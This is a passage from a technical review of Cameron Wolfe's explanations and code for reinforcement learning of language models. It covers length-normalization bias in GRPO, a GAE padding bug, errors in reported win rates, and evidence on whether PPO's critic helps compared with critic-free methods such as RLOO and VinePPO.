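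| Correct, 100 tokens | +0.5 | +0.005 |
| Wrong, 10 tokens | −0.5 | −0.05 |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −0.5 | −0.005 |

Because the divisor differs between completions, training maximizes the average of (R − b)/|y|, where |y| is the completion's length, instead of the average reward. A divisor shared by all completions would only lower the learning rate. A long wrong answer now scores higher than a short wrong one, so the model gains by writing more when it can't solve a problem, while it gains by writing less when it can. The baseline also affects what training favors, since with b = 0 every wrong answer would score 0 at any length.

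Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, identified this bias in GRPO. They found the same division in all five popular open-source PPO implementations they checked, so Wolfe's listing follows common practice. They suspect the division comes from pretraining code, where every text fills a fixed-length context and the divisor is therefore constant.

Liu and colleagues' remedy, Dr. GRPO, divides by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens, instead of each answer's length. It also drops GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics. Under ordinary GRPO, its answers kept getting longer even as the reward levelled off. Under Dr. GRPO, wrong answers were much shorter and accuracy didn't fall. Because they removed both divisions at once, the comparison doesn't show how much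 of the change came from removing the division by length.

Later papers disagree about the size of the effect. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026), the wrong answers of a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with the per-completion average tended to be longer than its correct ones, consistent with the argument. But *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the bias matters little in GRPO, because the contributions of good and bad completions roughly balance within a step. It finds a stronger effect in GSPO, a variant that compares the new and old policies over whole completions. The division certainly departs from the policy gradient, but the amount of harm seems to depend on the algorithm that uses it.

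### What the 2026 listings fix, and what they keep

The guide fixes most of these problems. Wolfe now selects the sampled tokens with `gather`, shifts the positions and masks the critic's loss. He also shifts the critic's output so that each token's baseline comes only from the text before it. In the REINFORCE listing, he detaches the log-probabilities inside the KL penalty and explains that the reward must be "a fixed constant" when it includes the penalty. The listing sums over tokens without dividing by length and still uses a batch mean as its baseline, with the footnote about bias.

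His PPO listing also avoids a numerical mismatch between generation and training. PPO divides each token's current probability by its probability when the model generated it, and before the first update this ratio should be exactly 1. Hugging Face found that in bf16, a low-precision number format, the log-probabilities from generation differ slightly from those the same model produces in training. In its example, the ratios for single tokens ranged from 0.89 to 1.09. RLOO multiplies the ratios over the whole completion, so small errors can build up, and PPO's limit on updates can drop a completion whose ratio is too far from 1. When Hugging Face built RLOO on the PPO loss, the limit removed about 20–40% of the batch data from the gradient, which Hugging Face attributed to these errors. Wolfe recomputes the old log-probabilities with the training model, so they match the current ones before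 the first update.

The PPO and GRPO listings divide by completion length, which introduces a bias that Wolfe explains and criticizes a few pages later. Code copied from either listing will have the same bias.

His account of the alternatives is also partly wrong. DAPO, a 2025 training recipe, divides the summed loss by the number of tokens in the batch, while Dr. GRPO divides it by a constant. Both methods therefore give every token in a batch equal weight. Wolfe writes that DAPO still favours longer completions and that Dr. GRPO doesn't, but under both, a longer completion contributes more in total only because it has more tokens, as it does in the derivation. Lambert shows the equal weighting with completions of 5 and 10 tokens. Averaging per completion gives their tokens weights of 0.20 and 0.10, while DAPO's divisor gives 0.067 to both and a constant of 10 gives 0.10 to both. The two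 methods differ in that DAPO's divisor changes from batch to batch.

The guide also contains a new error in its short program for generalized advantage estimation (GAE), the usual way to compute advantages in PPO. GAE works backwards from the end of a completion and should treat the value after the last token as zero, but Wolfe's program does this only at the end of the padded row. For a 10-token completion padded to 100 tokens, with a reward of 0.8 and a predicted value of 0.6 at its last token, the advantage at that token should be 0.2. If the critic outputs 0.5 on the padding, where it isn't trained, the program returns about 0.70 with Wolfe's settings. Lambert's version uses a mask to stop the calculation at the last real token. Wolfe's is correct only if all completions have the same length or the developer sets the padding values to zero beforehand.

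### Readers as checkers

Readers have found some errors in the code. In a comment on the GRPO post, one pointed out a line that subtracted the reference log-probabilities from themselves, and Wolfe confirmed the mistake and fixed it. The line was meant to estimate the KL divergence as r − log r − 1, where r is the reference model's probability of a token divided by the policy's. The mistake changed the estimate to r − 1, which averages to zero however far the policy has drifted from the reference model, so anyone monitoring the penalty would not have seen the drift. The mistake affected training less. Ignoring the division by length, it leaves the average gradient on the first update unchanged and only adds noise.

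Another reader asked whether the KL formulas in a figure were wrong and whether the ratio should be inverted. Nobody in the thread clearly answered. The sampling model's probability belongs in the denominator, as in the guide's code.

Under the PPO post, a reader asked why the program has one reward per completion when it computes an advantage for every token. Wolfe replied that language models usually receive a single outcome reward, which is "basically just broadcasted" to every token, and that the KL penalty supplies the per-token part. This is broadly right, but it blurs reward and return. Only the last token receives the outcome reward, which then counts towards every token's return. The reader concluded that a reward model could score each unfinished text and so give the exact expected return, but a model trained to judge finished texts doesn't do that. Wolfe answered that he was glad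 to have helped. In the guide, he computes returns as a separate, named quantity.

These threads are better evidence about clarity than about accuracy. Readers can see a repeated variable name on the page, but they have to work out the gradient to notice the attached KL penalty. Commenters on the REINFORCE post left thanks and a question about multi-turn conversations, and apparently none of them mentioned the penalty. Lambert's book is on GitHub, which suits corrections better because readers can file numbered issues and inspect each change. One reader pointed out that a formula left it unclear whether the advantage was inside the derivative, and Lambert moved the advantage to the front.

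## The experiments: are simple baselines enough for language models?

In his 2023 post on PPO, Wolfe calls the algorithm "incredibly easy to understand and use", and in the title he calls it the key to LLM alignment. He is mostly comparing it with TRPO, which is much harder to implement. His evidence comes from simulated control tasks, Atari games and OpenAI's choice of PPO for InstructGPT. By September 2025, he describes PPO as complex and computationally demanding, and argues that REINFORCE or RLOO can perform about as well. A month later, he subtitles another post on PPO "Understanding the complex RL algorithm that gave us modern LLMs". In his 2026 guide, he is milder about PPO, describing it as effective and still widely used. He recommends REINFORCE for its low computational demands and presents GRPO as a simpler algorithm that needs extra sampling.

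PPO hadn't changed, but Wolfe was now comparing it with methods that have no critic instead of with TRPO. He relied mainly on one 2024 study for this comparison.

### What PPO adds, and what it costs

PPO adds to REINFORCE a critic, which gives each token its own baseline, and a way to reuse completions. It takes several gradient steps on the same batch, usually two to four for language models. After the first step, the model no longer matches the one that generated the batch. PPO corrects for this by multiplying each token's advantage by the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability at generation.

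Clipping removes the incentive to push that ratio far from 1. Suppose a token had a probability of 0.10 when it was generated and has a positive advantage. With the common limit of 0.2, the token stops contributing to the gradient once its probability passes 0.12.

An RLHF run with PPO usually keeps four models in memory: the policy, the frozen reference model for the KL penalty, the reward model and the critic. REINFORCE needs only the first three. Removing the critic cuts memory by more than a quarter because the critic is trained, and training stores gradients and optimizer state as well as weights. In the guide, Wolfe estimates about 16 GB per billion parameters for a model in training and 2 GB for one that only runs. For models of 7 billion parameters each, the total is 252 GB with a critic and 140 GB without one, or 44% less, before counting activations. The reduction is smaller if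 the critic shares most of its weights with the policy.

Most PPO implementations combine the critic's predictions with the actual rewards through generalized advantage estimation (GAE). GAE starts from the critic's one-step error,

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

and adds up the errors from that token onwards, with weights that shrink at a rate set by λ, a number between 0 and 1:

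$$A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}$$

For example, suppose a three-token completion earns 0.8 at the end, there is no discount, and the critic predicts 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6 before the three tokens. The errors are −0.2, 0.3 and 0.2. With λ = 1, the first token's advantage is 0.3, which is the return minus the first prediction. With λ = 0.5 it is 0, and with λ = 0 it is −0.2. If the middle prediction of 0.3 was too low, a small λ makes the first token's advantage too low as well. With λ = 1, the critic serves only as a baseline, so its mistakes can add noise but not bias.

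### The 2024 study behind the change of mind

In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argued that PPO solves problems that language models mostly don't have. They trained Pythia-6.9B to summarize forum posts from the TL;DR dataset, and both Pythia-6.9B and Llama-7B to hold conversations, using Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues. For 1,000 test prompts, GPT-4 then chose between the trained model's answer and a reference answer from the dataset. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each method won.

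| Method | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Vanilla policy gradient (token-level, critic as baseline, no clipping) | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| REINFORCE, moving-average baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| RLOO, 2 completions per prompt | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RLOO, 4 completions per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

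Wolfe gives RLOO's margins over PPO as 10.4, 14.5 and 32.1 points. The last two are right, but the first should be 10.3. The paper's introduction also contains an error. It puts vanilla policy gradient's lead over PPO at 3.2 to 20.3 points, but the smallest gap in the table is 2.8.

Wolfe makes a more serious mistake when he describes the results as "win-rates against GPT-4". GPT-4 was the judge, and the 7-billion-parameter model beat the dataset's own reference summaries 77.9% of the time. That is much easier than beating GPT-4 that often, which would have been an extraordinary result in early 2024. Wolfe also says the evaluation used open-ended chat prompts, which doesn't fit the summaries.

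The table also shows how much each change contributes to the margins. On the Llama dialogues, switching from PPO to vanilla policy gradient gains 20.3 points, switching then to REINFORCE gains 3.0, and sampling four completions per prompt gains another 8.8. For the summaries, the gains are 2.8, 0.3 and 7.2. Only the middle step, which gains 0.3 to 3.0 points across the three experiments, replaces the token-level framing with the completion-level one. Yet Ahmadian and colleagues conclude from these results that modelling partial completions is unnecessary.

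Even that small step changes both the framing and the baseline, because it replaces the critic with a moving average of rewards. The framing alone makes no difference with a single outcome reward, so the gap must come from the baseline, from how the KL penalty is applied to each token, or from chance. The experiment is better evidence that the critic didn't justify the memory it used than that one framing beats the other.

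Wolfe recommends REINFORCE and RLOO as simple alternatives to giving up on RL, so the comparison with DPO, which doesn't use RL, matters for his advice. RLOO beat DPO in every test, but REINFORCE lost to DPO on both sets of dialogues, by 1.1 and 6.6 points. The results therefore support his advice better for RLOO than for REINFORCE.

The 32-point margin probably reflects this particular PPO run more than PPO in general. On the Llama dialogues, the PPO model's answers averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO with four completions and 104.4 for DPO. Something had pushed the PPO model towards very short replies, and a different setting might have avoided it. Ahmadian and colleagues tried two learning rates for PPO and three for RLOO but used the same rate for every method in the end, so the extra rate tried for RLOO probably made no difference. They don't mention a search over the critic's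 settings in their training details, and they acknowledge that they didn't check GPT-4's choices against human preferences.

### Why a simple baseline might be enough

Ahmadian and colleagues attribute their results to the model's starting point. A robot controller often starts with random weights, so noisy updates can wreck it, but a language model has already gone through pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. To test this explanation, they ran PPO on the Llama dialogues with λ at 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1, and the training reward increased with λ. They concluded that the variance was already so low that reducing it further wasn't worth the added bias, and Wolfe repeats this interpretation.

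A poor critic would also explain this pattern. Lowering λ makes the advantage depend more on the critic's later predictions, so if those predictions are bad, a low λ will hurt performance regardless of the variance. The test can't separate these explanations. It also doesn't show that the model can be trained without a critic, because the critic still supplies the baseline at λ = 1.

Clipping mattered little in this setting. It was active less than 5% of the time, and removing it together with the ratio slightly improved the reward, if anything. But Ahmadian and colleagues took only two gradient steps per batch, so the ratio couldn't change much. Wolfe's guide also describes MiniMax-M1, whose developers took 16 steps per batch. They found that clipping was excluding rare tokens such as "wait", which they considered important for reasoning, so they replaced it with a cap on the ratio that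 lets every token contribute.

The study also measured how concentrated the model's choices are. After the first token, the fine-tuned Llama model put about 60% of the probability on its top choice and more than 90% on its top 16, out of a vocabulary of about 32,000. Wolfe infers that the set of completions the model is likely to generate is "quite small", but that doesn't follow. If the top token had a probability of 0.6 at each of 50 steps, the completion made entirely of top choices would have a probability of about one in 120 billion. Even with few plausible options at each step, the model has a vast number of plausible completions. The measurement makes low variance more believable, but it is weak support for treating the whole completion as one action from a small set.

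### What the replication confirmed

Hugging Face repeated the summarization experiment in June 2024 with Pythia models of 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. GPT-4 again compared each summary with a reference. With two completions per prompt, the larger RLOO model won 78.7% of these comparisons, slightly above the best result that Ahmadian and colleagues reported. The smaller one won 40.1%, up from 21.3% before RL.

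RLOO used roughly 50–70% less GPU memory than PPO. It ran twice as fast with the small model and up to three times as fast with the large one. Wolfe reports these figures correctly. They come from one library's implementations, so another setup could give different savings, but some saving is to be expected because RLOO trains one model instead of two.

On quality, Hugging Face says only that RLOO is competitive with PPO, so it reproduced RLOO's score but not a ten-point lead over PPO. Hugging Face based its PPO code on an earlier project on getting PPO's details right for the same task, so its PPO may well have been stronger than the one in the 2024 paper. Both studies support Wolfe's more cautious claim that simple methods perform about as well as PPO for less money, but only the 2024 paper supports the claim that they consistently outperform it.

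### Critic-free training after 2024

The models in those studies are now old and small, and their answers were short. In 2025, much of the research moved to reasoning models, which may write thousands of tokens before a program checks the final answer. GRPO, which needs no critic, spread quickly after DeepSeek used it to train R1, and the developers of Qwen 3 adopted its variant GSPO. These models show that critic-free training works at a large scale, but not whether a good critic would have worked better, since developers also choose methods for their cost and ease of use.

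In *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, Zihe Liu, Jiashun Liu and colleagues (2025) tested many of the additions to GRPO one at a time to see which were worth having. They ran every test in the same software, on Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, and sampled eight answers per problem, each up to 8,192 tokens long. They used both base models and versions that had already gone through alignment training, and sampled 5,000 training problems at each of three levels of difficulty.

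The final recipe, Lite PPO, keeps just two techniques. The first is DAPO's equal weighting of every token in the batch. The second subtracts the group's mean reward but divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. Suppose seven of eight answers are right, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. GRPO divides by the group's own standard deviation, 0.33, and gives the wrong answer an advantage of −2.65. If the standard deviation across the batch is 0.5, Lite PPO gives it −1.75, so a nearly solved problem has less influence on the update.

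Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, Lite PPO beat both GRPO and DAPO, a more elaborate recipe. This supports Wolfe's preference for simple methods, but it is little evidence on whether critics help, because none of the three methods has one. Despite its name, Lite PPO takes only its loss from PPO and gets its advantages from REINFORCE. Zihe Liu and colleagues also found that the effects of most techniques depend heavily on the setup. Equal token weights helped base models but did little for aligned ones, which gained only about 2% in accuracy from further training in the baseline runs.

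### What a good critic could add

A group average doesn't show which part of a long solution mattered. Suppose a model solves a problem a quarter of the time. In one correct solution, it restates the problem, finds the key idea, does some routine algebra and writes the answer. The table shows the advantage of each step under three methods, assuming the group average and the values are exact.

| Step | Chance of success, before and after | Group average as baseline | Value as baseline (λ = 1) | Change in value (λ = 0) |
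|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restatement | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Key idea | 0.25, 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Algebra | 0.90, 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Answer | 0.90, 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

With exact values, all three methods give the same gradient on average, but their noise can differ greatly. The group average gives the restatement as much credit as the key idea, and training needs many other samples to cancel that out. The last column puts nearly all the credit on the step that changed the outcome. All of this information comes from a single reward at the end.

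In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) found that PPO's critics provide very little of it in practice. On mathematics problems, the critics were barely better than chance at ranking alternative next steps. This makes it more plausible that a poor critic also explains the λ result, although Ahmadian and colleagues worked with dialogues rather than mathematics.

VinePPO replaces the critic with sampling. It has the model finish a partial solution several times and uses the average reward as the value of that position. To save computation, it does this once per reasoning step and gives every token in the step the same advantage. The estimates are noisy but unbiased, and more samples reduce the noise.

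Kazemnejad and colleagues trained models of 1.1 billion and 7 billion parameters on school and competition mathematics, with a reward only for a correct final answer. VinePPO beat PPO, GRPO and RLOO. Its iterations were generally slower because of the extra sampling, but it reached the other methods' best accuracy in as little as a third of the total time. It also scored higher on test problems at any given training accuracy.

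This is a better test of credit assignment than the 2024 comparison of PPO and RLOO. Kazemnejad and colleagues searched extensively for good PPO settings, then gave VinePPO the same settings and changed only how it estimated advantages. PPO was therefore well tuned, and the improvement must come from the better value estimates. The main limits are that the models were small and every task was a math problem with a checkable answer.

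Other developers have tried to fix the critic. *Reinforced MLLM* (2025), a survey of RL for models that handle images as well as text, describes a method called VC-PPO that addresses two problems. First, developers usually initialize the critic from a reward model, which biases its early predictions, so VC-PPO trains the critic alone before training the policy. Second, when λ is below 1, the final reward has less weight for tokens further from the end of the text. At λ = 0.95, its weight falls to 0.6% for a token 100 positions earlier. VC-PPO therefore uses separate settings of λ for the critic and the policy.

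In *VAPO*, Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025) built on this work and added seven techniques to PPO. With a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, they beat GRPO and DAPO on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Several of them had also worked on DAPO, so they probably didn't neglect it as a baseline. The result shows that a method with a critic can beat leading methods without one, although one competition is a narrow test. It's unclear how much of the gain came from the critic, because some of the seven techniques concern exploration. A theoretical critique, *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of VAPO* (2025), questions whether such a critic can be accurate enough over long chains of reasoning, but it doesn't dispute the score.

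### Are per-token advantages unnecessary?

In a comment under his October 2025 post, Wolfe told a reader that treating each token separately, as PPO does, is "complicated and unnecessary" when the only reward is for the finished completion. He presented this as a common criticism of PPO, but he had made the same point himself in the REINFORCE post, about both the RLHF experiments of Ahmadian and colleagues and outcome rewards in general.

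The claim holds up fairly well for RLHF on short answers, where methods without per-token values at least matched PPO with far fewer computing resources. It fails as a general rule about outcome rewards, because VinePPO used only outcome rewards and still gained from treating steps differently. A single final reward doesn't label individual tokens, but the chance of earning it changes as the response is generated, and an algorithm that can estimate that chance learns more from each sample. The experiments are stronger evidence against badly trained critics than against per-token credit.

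For agents, Wolfe's guide already lists rewards for intermediate steps among the common design patterns, because they help assign credit over long sequences of actions. VinePPO's method is harder to apply to agents. It can return to any point in a mathematical solution by feeding the text back in, but an agent's actions can also change its environment, as when booking a plane ticket updates a database. To sample several continuations from each step, developers would have to save and restore the whole environment. Where they can't, they need a learned critic or intermediate rewards to get the same kind of information.
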